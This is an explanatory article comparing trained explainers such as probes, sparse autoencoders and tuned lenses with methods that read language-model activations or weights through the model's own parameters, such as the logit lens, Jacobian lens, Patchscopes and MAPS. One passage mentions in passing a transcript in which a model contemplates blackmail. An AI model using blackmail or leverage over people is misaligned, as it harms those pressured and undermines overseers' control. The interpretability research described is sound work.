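# Trained explainers versus explanations built only from a model's own weights

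## What an explainer is and where its parameters come from

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how that produces their behaviour. Most of this work now concerns large language models, which take in text and predict what comes next. These models compute with long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. An explainer is anything that turns the numbers inside a model into something a person can read, such as a label, a list of words or a paragraph of English. The network it explains is called the target model.

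An explainer needs parameters, the stored numbers that determine what a network computes. Researchers who build a trained explainer fit new parameters by minimising a loss, which measures error over many examples. An own-weight method uses only the parameters the target model already has. Supporters of training argue that a model's internal formats need translation and that a learned translation works best. Supporters of own-weight methods answer that a capable trained explainer can produce good answers that depend little on the model it is explaining. Some researchers think the origin of the parameters is secondary. They trust an explanation when changing the model's internals as it suggests changes the model's behaviour to match.

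### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. The number of entries in that vector is the model's width, and 4,096 is a common size. The vector becomes the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream at any layer is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues write out this sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, and most explainers take activations as input.

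Each layer has two kinds of component. One kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by a query matrix to get a query, and the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by a key matrix to get keys. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets, and the shares sum to one. A value matrix extracts content from each position, and the head sums this content, weighted by the shares. An output matrix then converts the sum back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at the current position.

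Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, multiply these four matrices in pairs. The query-key product determines where a head takes information from, and the output-value product determines what it carries over. Both products are fixed after training, so anyone with the weights can inspect them without running the model.

A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Its input matrix compares the vector at that position with thousands of stored patterns, and a nonlinear function damps the weak matches. The output matrix then adds a stored vector for each remaining pattern, scaled by the strength of the match. Researchers often describe the layer as a memory, with the patterns as keys and the stored vectors as values.

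After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. Because the layers only add to the stream, the final scores are a sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward layer and the original embedding, though normalisation complicates the arithmetic a little. This motivates the logit lens, the oldest and simplest method of reading activations with only the model's own weights. It multiplies an activation from halfway through the model, or the output of a single head, directly by the unembedding matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

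### Decodable, used and computed

Suppose a model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and has to produce a verb. The subject, "keys", is plural, but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Someone studying the activation at "cabinet" might want to know three things.

One question is whether the plural is decodable there, meaning that some reader can recover it from the activation. Another is whether the model uses it, which a researcher can test by deleting the plural from the activation, or flipping it to singular, and checking whether "are" becomes "is". A third is how the model computes the verb: which head copied the grammatical number from "keys", and which components used it to raise the score for "are".

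An answer to one of these does not settle the others. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so a property that can be decoded may play no part in what the model does next. If deleting information changes nothing, the model might only be holding a second copy elsewhere. And a researcher can know that the model uses the plural at "cabinet" without knowing how the plural got there. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from techniques that find its algorithms.

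Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of "decodable" property: those encoded in an activation and those only computable from it. If an activation preserves the whole sentence, a powerful enough reader can infer almost anything about the sentence, including things the target model never computed. An explanation should therefore count as faithful only if it is true of the target model's own states or computation, which a plausible explanation may not be.

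### How much each explainer fits

An explainer can learn more for itself when researchers fit more parameters. The counts below assume a target model of width 4,096 and a dictionary of 65,536 entries, which is 16 times the width. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 times as the low end of the typical range.

| Explainer | What researchers fit | Numbers fitted for one layer |
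|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, projections of weight matrices | Nothing | 0 |
| Linear probe, a small classifier for one yes-or-no property | One direction and an offset | 4,097 |
| Probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units | Two small matrices | about 4.1 million |
| Tuned lens, a logit lens with a correction in front | One affine map (a matrix and an offset) | 16.8 million |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE), a dictionary of directions that rebuilds each activation from a few entries | An encoder and a decoder | 537 million |
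| Transcoder, a sparse imitation of one feed-forward layer | An encoder and a decoder | 537 million |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA), which puts an activation into words and rebuilds it from them | A copy of the target model and a truncated copy | billions |

The SAE figure comes from two 4,096 × 65,536 matrices of about 268 million numbers each, plus some small offsets. Most of these methods need a separate explainer for every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of this width, has 32 layers, so a full set of tuned-lens maps has about 537 million numbers, the same as one SAE. A full set of SAEs has some 17 billion, about twice as many as the model itself.

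In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two networks. The verbalizer is a language model with the target's full architecture that receives an activation and describes it in words. The reconstructor, which must recover the activation from that description, has only the target's layers up to the one under study, followed by an affine map. For an 8-billion-parameter model read at layer 20, the two networks together use roughly 13 billion parameters to explain a single layer.

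The loss matters as well as the number of parameters, because it determines what those parameters learn to do. A probe learns to match labels that a researcher supplies. An activation oracle, a verbalizer that answers questions about activations, learns to give answers that its trainers already knew from the text. SAEs and NLAs have no labels in their main objective and learn to reconstruct the activation. The tuned lens learns to match the target model's own final prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, who introduced it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), chose this objective partly so that the lens would have no incentive to learn more than the model has learned. Its 16.8 million parameters may therefore be less of a concern than the 4.1 million in a mid-sized probe.

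The line between trained and untrained explainers is also less sharp than the table suggests, and the Jacobian lens is hard to classify. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) takes the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at an earlier layer, which shows how a small change at that layer would affect the final stream. It then averages this derivative over token positions and a thousand prompts. For a model of width 4,096, the result is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for each layer, the same shape as a tuned lens's matrix. The lens multiplies the activation by this matrix before the usual normalisation and unembedding.

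The Jacobian lens's matrix is calculated directly from the model and the prompts, without an optimiser. Yet Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, describes these lenses as "fitted" for each model, and the LessWrong review mentions the compute needed to "train" one. This wording is loose but partly justified, because the average is the matrix with the smallest total squared distance from the individual derivatives, so calculating it could be described as minimising a loss. The important difference from a tuned lens is that nobody adjusts the matrix to bring the lens's readings closer to a right answer. The researcher still chooses the texts, so the label Zhang and colleagues use for a different family of methods, "training-free but data-dependent", suits the Jacobian lens well. It seems fair to count it among the own-weight methods with that qualification.

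Patchscopes also complicates the distinction, because its explainer is complex even when it has a zero in the right-hand column. A researcher inserts an activation from the target model into a second run of a model, on a prompt that invites a description, and reads what the model writes. If both runs use the same model, the researcher fits no parameters, but the description still draws on billions of existing parameters and the factual knowledge they hold.

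### When the explainer supplies the answer

The standing objection to trained explainers is that a good score may reflect the explainer's abilities rather than the target model's contents. This can happen in three ways.

The explainer may learn the labelling task from its training data. Suppose a probe labels words by part of speech, and the activation for "dog" reveals only which word it is. A large enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, and do the same for the rest of the vocabulary. It will then score well even if the model never represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue more generally that if an activation preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task the researcher chooses. Researchers can guard against this by keeping probes small, but the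 model may store a useful property in a nonlinear form, which a linear probe would miss.

Or the explainer may recover the input text from the activation and answer from that text. This is mainly a concern with verbalizers, since they are language models with knowledge of their own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions a person called Alice and a question about her country of origin. If the target model represented the country in the activation, the verbalizer can report it. But if the activation reveals only that the text was about Alice, a verbalizer with its own knowledge of Alice can still give the right country, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the target model represented it.

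Li and colleagues therefore ask whether verbalizers convey privileged information, meaning information available from the model's internals but not from outside, for instance by reading the input or prompting the model. A description of the input text does little to help interpret the model, because the researcher already has the text. A Patchscopes reading could have the same problem, even though it involves no trained explainer parameters.

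The remaining possibility is that the explainer reproduces the model's outputs through a different mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note by Olah (2025), compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which return the same sorted list through quite different steps. The note treats SAEs as fairly safe from this problem because an SAE only redescribes an activation. If its entries make sense and rebuild the vector, they are a valid account of what the vector contains. A transcoder stands in for part of the computation, which is a much stronger claim. It could closely match a layer's outputs on its training texts through some other mechanism, and its outputs might then differ from the layer's on unfamiliar text.

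Olah sees a limit to how far this can go. Each transcoder replaces a single step and must match the model's true intermediate state immediately afterwards, which leaves little room to depart from the model's own computation. This constraint looks weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines that case.

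Own-weight methods leave little or no room for an explainer to learn the task, but the model's own matrices may be poorly suited to the vector being explained. The unembedding matrix developed alongside the final layer, and an activation from layer 6 may not be in a compatible format. Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as what remains of the model if every later layer adds zero. Real layers may add something far from zero even on average, and the later part of the network may depend on it. The model can also store the same property in different directions at different depths. Zhang and colleagues add that it may be less safe to assume a shared format for the outputs of individual heads and feed-forward layers than for the residual stream.

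A mismatch of this kind can produce noise, which is hard to interpret because the activation may hold nothing of interest or may hold plenty of information in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode. It can also produce a list of plausible words that is wrong, for example because the lens favours certain vocabulary items regardless of the text, and a reader could not detect the error from the words alone.

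## The case for reading activations through the model's own later layers

A language model can already turn an activation into words using its later layers, final normalisation and unembedding matrix. Supporters of own-weight methods prefer to use these parts rather than train a new explainer, because the parts have not been trained on the researcher's task.

Suppose an explainer returns "spider" for an activation from a model that is reading about "the animal that spins webs". A probe could have learned the link between webs and spiders from its labelled examples. The logit lens isn't trained on examples, and it uses the same matrix whatever the researcher is looking for. If it returns "spider", the link between the activation and that word comes from the target model's own training, unless the match is a coincidence.

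Own-weight readers also need no labels. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) object that linear probes take a lot of data to train and can detect only a small, predefined set of concepts. A lens scores every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), so it can reveal something nobody was looking for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens picked up a protein's biological function from activations on its raw amino-acid sequence, without a predefined list of functions.

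The readings are also already in words, because each direction in a lens corresponds to a token. Someone still has to name each direction in an SAE, usually by studying the texts that activate it. How useful these advantages are depends on how each method handles the layers between the activation and the output.

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Write h for the residual stream at some intermediate layer and z for the residual stream after the last layer. Then

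z = h + (the sum of everything the later layers add)

The model's scores are U · norm(z), where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The logit lens leaves out the sum in brackets and computes U · norm(h).

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example with Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the lens lists generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

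John Hewitt argues in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, that the additive formula does not prove these readings are valid. The later layers compute their additions from h itself, through nonlinear functions, so the sum in brackets depends on h and may not be small. Hewitt also points out that any feed-forward network can be written as a sum of this kind, even one without a residual stream, by giving the latest layer a weight of one and all earlier layers zero. The logit lens therefore has to be judged by its results, since the formula alone does not justify it.

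The results are often good, plausibly because layers tend to keep the residual stream in the same format. Hewitt thinks residual connections probably make it easier for a network to learn functions that pass information along additively, and a layer with little to contribute can add almost nothing and leave the format unchanged. But a model could also rotate the stream at every layer, with each layer adapted to the format it receives. The logit lens would then return gibberish, even though the model's outputs would be exactly the same.

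### Dividing the final score among components

Researchers can use the same sum to work out which components produced a prediction, a technique called direct logit attribution. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) expands the whole model into a sum of paths from input tokens to output scores. One path runs from the embedding to the unembedding without passing through any layer, so it can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

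To attribute a score, a researcher takes the output of each component and multiplies it by the row of the unembedding matrix for the token in question. It is usually more informative to use the difference between two rows, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" again, and suppose the model scores "are" 3.0 points above "is". The attribution might look like this (the numbers are invented):

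| Component | Contribution to "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|
| Attention head that copies the plural from "keys" | +2.2 |
| A late feed-forward layer | +1.1 |
| Original embedding of "cabinet" | −0.5 |
| Everything else | +0.2 |
| Total | +3.0 |

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number that depends on all the components together. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because everything it does apart from this variable scaling can be merged into the neighbouring weights. A researcher can record the divisor from the run being studied and treat it as a constant, so that the components' contributions add up exactly.

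Direct logit attribution has one advantage over the logit lens. It accounts for a score the model actually produced, so it doesn't require assuming that the later layers do nothing. Its main limitation is that it measures only each component's direct effect on the score. If an early head copies the plural and a late feed-forward layer uses it to raise the score for "are", the method attributes the increase to the late layer and may attribute almost none of it to the head. A small direct contribution therefore doesn't show that a component was unimportant.

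### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the later layers with a linear map that represents their average effect. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. If a tiny increase in entry 7 of h makes entry 12 of z grow twice as fast, the table has a 2 in row 12, column 7. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens's matrix for a given layer as

J = the average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(t) over many texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards

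and the reading of an activation as

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

Softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. The formula includes later positions t′ because attention carries information forward, so an activation can affect words the model produces well after the next one. The top tokens are words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix, which means that the later layers, on average, pass the stream on unchanged.

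The paper averages the derivative over many unrelated texts, even though the model's exact derivative on the prompt under study is available, because a derivative from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with its use of the concept in that context. Strengthening the France direction should raise the score for "Paris" in "The capital of France is" and for "French" in "Most people in France speak". A reader who wants to know what the activation represents would like to see "France" in both cases. Averaging should largely remove the effects specific to one context and leave the effect that the contexts share.

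The standard recipe uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's pretraining data. For each sequence, a program runs the model, then does one backward pass for each entry of z to find how that entry responds to every entry of the earlier activations. Each pass covers all the layers and positions, so a model of width 4,096 needs 4,096 passes per sequence.

Few of the details seem to matter much. Ten sequences are enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses on the paper's own tests, and changes such as leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence didn't meaningfully improve the results. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the default lens stops at the second-to-last layer. Including the last layer sometimes added noise, possibly because that layer specialises in making small adjustments to the next-token probabilities.

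Each row of the product U · J is a direction for one token, so a researcher can also use a single row to check an activation for "spider", much as with a linear probe but without collecting examples of spiders.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a model of width 2 with a vocabulary of two tokens. The unembedding matrix reads the first number in the stream as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". At some intermediate layer the activation is h = (3, 1), and the later layers together rotate the stream by 90 degrees anticlockwise. Such a rotation turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so the final stream is z = (−1, 3). (Normalisation would rescale both numbers without changing which is larger, so it can be left out.)

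| Reading | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, from h | 3 | 1 | cat |
| Jacobian lens, from J h | −1 | 3 | dog |
| The model's own output, from z | −1 | 3 | dog |

The later layers can produce the rotation in a residual stream by adding (−4, 2) to h. The logit lens gives the wrong answer because it treats that addition as zero. The Jacobian lens gives the right answer because the derivative of a rotation is the rotation itself, whatever the text, so J matches the later layers exactly.

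Real layers respond differently to different texts. Suppose they rotate the stream anticlockwise in three quarters of texts and clockwise in the rest. The two rotations are opposites, so J is now half the anticlockwise rotation, and J h = (−0.5, 1.5). The lens still puts "dog" first, which is correct for most texts. On a text with the clockwise rotation, the final stream is (1, −3) and the model outputs "cat". Whether this counts as a mistake by the lens depends on what the researcher wanted, since the lens was built to show what a direction usually leads to. If the two rotations were equally common, J would be zero and the lens would give no reading.

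### Letting the model describe the vector

A ranked list of tokens is a limited description of an activation. In 2024, two groups independently proposed having an unmodified model describe the activation in whole sentences.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for reading an activation saved from a source text. The researcher runs the model a second time on a prompt containing a placeholder and, at a chosen layer, replaces the placeholder's activation with the saved one. The prompt determines what sort of information comes out. "The capital of X is" tests whether the model can get from the saved activation to a capital city, while "Tell me facts about X" is more open-ended.

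The researcher can also transform the saved activation before inserting it, and many older techniques are special cases of this method. Inserting the activation unchanged at the last layer of the same model gives the logit lens, and passing it through a trained affine map first gives the tuned lens.

One example uses the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" and Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. The second prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, which is replaced with the activation of the phrase's last token. When that activation comes from layer 1 or 2, the model describes a country in the United Kingdom, evidently Wales. With activations from layers 4 and 5, it describes a royal title. It doesn't describe Diana herself until layer 6, when it gives her dates, her marriage and her charity work. The early layers seem to assemble the name gradually, drawing in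 words from further back.

SelfIE works in much the same way. Chen and colleagues give Llama 2 70B Chat a prompt in which the user's message is five placeholder tokens and the reply begins with the opening of a summary of that message. At layer 3, they overwrite all five placeholders with the activation, whichever layer it came from, and the model then completes the summary.

Inserting an activation back into the model avoids the final unembedding's trouble with early layers, but it also assumes that formats are compatible across layers. If an activation from layer 40 goes in at layer 3, the early layers must be able to process a late-layer format. Chen and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the residual stream gives the layers a shared format. They found that insertion before layer 20 generally worked better, perhaps because a later insertion leaves too few layers to carry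 the information to the output.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues identify a different problem with inserting an activation at a late layer. The earlier layers have already processed the placeholder, and the words that follow it can still attend to what those layers computed, which may contaminate the description.

The quality of a description also depends on how well the model follows instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked for a choice between two options, the 7B version of Llama 2 gave some other answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for the 70B version. Among responses that followed the instruction, the smaller models were about as accurate as the large one. A failed reading from a small model may therefore be due more to the model's trouble following instructions than to the activation.

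### Whether a frozen model brings its own knowledge

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information, so a correct description may include information that the activation didn't hold. Their design does guarantee that nothing else from the source text reaches the second run. They claim only that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help of the remaining layers.

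The layer 6 activation may have contained Diana's dates, or it may only have identified her, leaving the second run to recall them. The change in descriptions from one layer to the next is better evidence about the target model. Each activation went in at the layer it came from, so the explainer had fewer layers left to process the later ones. The explainer is therefore unlikely to be responsible for the improvement from "Wales" to "Diana".

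Chen and colleagues try to filter out some of the additions with a relevancy score. They compare the probability of each word in a description with and without the inserted activation, keeping the preceding words the same. In their example, "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the model would probably follow "Mount Everest is a popular" with "tourist attraction" even without the activation, so those words should score low.

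The score identifies text that follows from the description's own earlier words, but not facts that the second run retrieves because of the activation. If an activation indicates only that the text was about Alice, the name of her country will still score high, because the model would have been unlikely to write it without the activation.

When both runs use the same model, any knowledge the explaining run adds at least belongs to the target model, which is an advantage over a separately trained describer. But this shows only that the model could have worked out the country, not that it did so while reading the source text. When the explainer is a bigger model, as when Ghandeharioun and colleagues use Vicuna 13B to describe activations from Vicuna 7B, the added knowledge may not belong to the target model at all. Li and colleagues found that, for some tasks, activation descriptions seem to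 add nothing to what the describing model could get from the input text alone.

The lenses are much less prone to this problem, because one matrix multiplication and a normalisation can do little fact lookup. The Jacobian lens can still have it to some extent, because J includes some of what the later layers do on average. If strengthening the France direction raised the score for "Paris" across most kinds of text, the association would remain in J after averaging, and "Paris" could appear in a reading before the model had computed it.

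### What the supporters concede

Researchers who favour the lenses acknowledge their limits. The most obvious is that a lens can output only single tokens. "Prompt injection" comes out as two separate words, and in one transcript where a model contemplates blackmail, the Jacobian lens can show the act only as "black".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the template lens, an extension to longer words. Claude writes short passages that lead up to a given word without using it, and the researchers average the target model's activations at the end of those passages. They then adjust the average to find the direction that best separates these contexts from others. The template lens does read out "blackmail", but someone has to choose its vocabulary of about 12,700 words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Like the tuned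 lens, it sometimes skips the intermediate concept and gives the answer too early. A further extension to whole phrases requires fine-tuning two extra models. Broadening the vocabulary therefore removes much of the simplicity that made own-weight reading attractive.

The Jacobian lens is also a first-order approximation. It applies a derivative, which describes the effect of a very small change, to an entire activation. Suppose a later feed-forward layer responds to a concept only when the concept's strength passes a threshold. Below the threshold the derivative is zero, even though a larger change would matter a lot. Averaging over texts mixes derivatives from both sides of the threshold without recording which side the current activation is on.

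In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise. The paper leaves open whether those layers lack content the model could put into words or hold such content in a form the averaged matrix cannot decode. Some readings in later layers also make no sense, and nobody has yet established why.

Even a clear reading leaves out how its concepts fit together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has the eight legs, or how the model got from one concept to the next. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 coming to the top at successively deeper layers. These are the calculation's variables in the right order, but the lens doesn't show the algorithm that adds 4 to 17. Direct logit attribution shows a little more, because it can identify the heads and feed-forward layers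 that raised the score for 49, but it doesn't show how they arrived at what they wrote.

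## The case for reading the weight matrices without running the model

The lenses and Patchscopes need an activation, so someone has to choose a text and run the model on it. Reading the weight matrices requires neither step. The weights are the same for every input and, together with the architecture, determine what the model computes on each one. An accurate reading of them would therefore also hold for texts nobody has thought to try.

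Dar, Geva and colleagues argue in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) that interpretations based on activations depend on the chosen inputs and may not generalise to others. Elhelo and Geva add in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) that an attention head can behave differently on different inputs. Finding everything a head does might require running the model on its whole training corpus, which may not be available.

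A single number in a weight matrix means nothing by itself, since the same model could work equally well with a rotated residual stream. To get around this, Elhage and colleagues propose multiplying matrices together until the rows and columns of the product both correspond to tokens.

### Attention heads as tables of tokens

Write E for the embedding matrix, U for the unembedding matrix, and Q, K, V and O for a head's query, key, value and output matrices. With the embedding and unembedding matrices added, the head's output-value and query-key products become:

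what it promotes = U · O · V · E

where it looks = Eᵀ · Qᵀ · K · E

Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the output-value table shows how much the head raises one token's score when it attends fully to another. An entry in the query-key table shows how strongly the current token matches an earlier one, before softmax turns the matches into shares of attention.

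Elhage and colleagues studied small models with only attention layers. Leaving aside normalisation and token positions, these tables and the direct path from embedding to unembedding fully describe a one-layer model. The tables showed patterns such as "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament.

Reading the weights also revealed mistakes. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the other links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither covers all three words. A researcher can find this error in the weights without having to think of a prompt that triggers it.

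### A copying head with three tokens

Suppose a model of width 2 has a vocabulary of "Ann", "Bob" and "to". Their embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unembedding matrix uses the same three vectors. The head's value matrix leaves a vector unchanged and its output matrix doubles it.

When the head attends to "Ann", it reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 0). To score a token, multiply (2, 0) by that token's vector entry by entry and add the results. This gives 2 for "Ann", 0 for "Bob" and −2 for "to". The same calculation for the other tokens completes the output-value table:

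| Attended token | Effect on "Ann" | Effect on "Bob" | Effect on "to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| to | −2 | −2 | +4 |

The diagonal is positive, so every token raises its own score, which is what copying means here.

Now suppose the query-key product reverses the sign of the current token's vector. At "to", the query is (1, 1), which scores 1 against "Ann", 1 against "Bob" and −2 against "to". On the text "Ann to", softmax gives "Ann" about 95% of the attention. The head then adds roughly 1.8 to the score for "Ann" and subtracts 1.7 from the score for "to". Together, the two tables show that at "to", this head attends to an earlier name and raises the score for repeating it.

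A real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a table with 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarize it with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the table is a mixture of tokens that comes back in the same proportions, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the mixture grows. In the example, "Ann plus Bob minus twice to" comes back six times as large and "Ann minus Bob" comes back twice as large, so their eigenvalues are 6 and 2. The third eigenvalue is 0 because the stream has only two dimensions. A positive eigenvalue means that a group of tokens raises the scores of its own members and lowers those of an opposing group, here names against "to" and "Ann" against "Bob".

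In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues should be about equally common. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which suggests copying, and inspecting the tables by hand suggested the same. The test shows only that a head copies on average, so it isn't conclusive. For example, the table with rows (−1, −2) and (4, 5) has two positive eigenvalues, 1 and 3, yet the first token lowers its own score.

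The tables become harder to use with a second layer, because its heads take the first layer's output as input along with the embeddings. Elhage and colleagues found second-layer "induction heads", which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. To explain this from the weights, they had to include a first-layer head that moves information about each token to the next position. Their explanation implied that induction heads would work on any repeated sequence, and the heads did continue repeated strings of random tokens, which look nothing like the training text.

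These longer products are easy to get wrong. A software bug affected the original diagram of how the heads combine, and the corrected diagram showed more interaction between them. The number of possible pairs of heads also grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Finding a head's function in larger models

Elhelo and Geva apply the output-value table to six models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their method, MAPS, starts with a list of token pairs that express a relation, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for countries and capitals. For each head, it calculates the share of pairs in which the second token is among those the head promotes most when it attends to the first. A head counts as implementing the relation if the share is at least 15%. The researchers chose this threshold partly by comparing the heads with randomly initialised ones.

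They then checked these scores against the heads' outputs on short prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals, but for a word's last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the surrounding words. A high correlation shows that context changes the head's output little. It doesn't show that tokens are the right way to describe that output, because both sides of the comparison use the unembedding matrix to turn vectors into tokens.

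Removing heads is a more independent test. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia 12B, an open model, after the researchers set the outputs of selected heads to zero.

| Task | All heads present | Without the heads MAPS selected | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

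Accuracy on unrelated tasks usually fell much less. The effects were often smaller in the Llama models, though in 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded both comparisons.

MAPS also found every name-copying and capital-city head that earlier studies had identified by running GPT-2 small and medium, plus 71 more heads that seem to have similar functions. The earlier studies looked at particular tasks, so they could easily have missed heads that matter for other tasks. Reading the weights should find such heads.

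A researcher without a relation in mind has to decide which of the table's billions of entries to look at. They could take the largest entries. Elhelo and Geva instead pick the tokens whose embeddings the head enlarges most and list what it promotes for each of them. In GPT-2 XL, the average overlap between the two selections was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the weights cover all inputs, a person reads only a small sample of the table's entries, and that sample depends heavily on how they choose it.

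Using their own selection, Elhelo and Geva asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern it could find. It found one in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. For example, one head maps "day" to "month", "month" to "year" and "year" to "decade". In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present.

### Feed-forward layers and the rest of the parameters

Multiplying one of a feed-forward layer's stored vectors by the unembedding matrix gives a ranking of the vocabulary that is the same for every input. The input determines only how much of that vector the layer adds.

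In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether these rankings are meaningful to people. They sampled ten stored vectors per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students who didn't know the context looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

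The students linked 55.1% of the top tokens to some concept in WikiLM and 37% in GPT-2. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the figures were 22.7% and 16%. The stored vectors are clearly more meaningful than random ones, but people also find patterns in a fair amount of noise.

A layer's output was harder to interpret than the single stored vectors that make it up. When common function words and punctuation don't count as concepts, the students could label only 11.8% of the top tokens for GPT-2's layer outputs, compared with 36.7% for single stored vectors. A layer's output blends many stored vectors into one, which is a reason to study the weights even when activations are available.

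Geva and colleagues also cut toxic language in GPT-2 almost in half by strengthening ten stored vectors. Belrose and colleagues tried a related edit, switching off the vectors that looked most toxic. When they chose the vectors with the logit lens, the share of toxic generations from OPT-125M, a small open model, fell from 50% to 43%. Four other small models showed no significant improvement.

Dar and colleagues extend the projection to every kind of parameter, including the patterns that feed-forward layers match against and all four attention matrices. They reason that if the residual stream makes sense when expressed in tokens, the matrices that read from it should too. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the change in its weights, which often corresponded to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Oddly, this held for the parameters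 that read from the stream but not for those that write to it.

They also compared copies of BERT, an older language model, trained from different random starting weights. After projection, each layer in one copy tended to match the same layer in the other, but the unprojected weights showed no such pattern. A harder test used the embedding matrices to connect the lower part of one GPT-2 model to the top layers of another, without further training. Only 3 of 11 attempts did clearly better than chance at classifying reviews, reaching about 70% accuracy.

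### The main directions of a matrix

Projecting one stored vector at a time assumes that single vectors are the right units. Singular value decomposition (SVD) instead derives units from the whole matrix by splitting it into a sum of simple parts. Each part measures how much of one direction is present in the input, multiplies that amount by a singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. The parts with the largest singular values have the largest effects.

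Belrose and colleagues credit Millidge and Black with applying this to language models in 2022, using feed-forward matrices and the output-value products of attention heads. Projecting the directions into the vocabulary often gave recognisable groups of tokens, such as prepositions or countries, and researchers could edit a direction to make specific tokens less likely.

Later work develops the idea. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate computations that share one head or feed-forward layer. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each part of a feed-forward matrix as a detector paired with an effect. Its method finds the main pathways in GPT-2 models orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an explainer.

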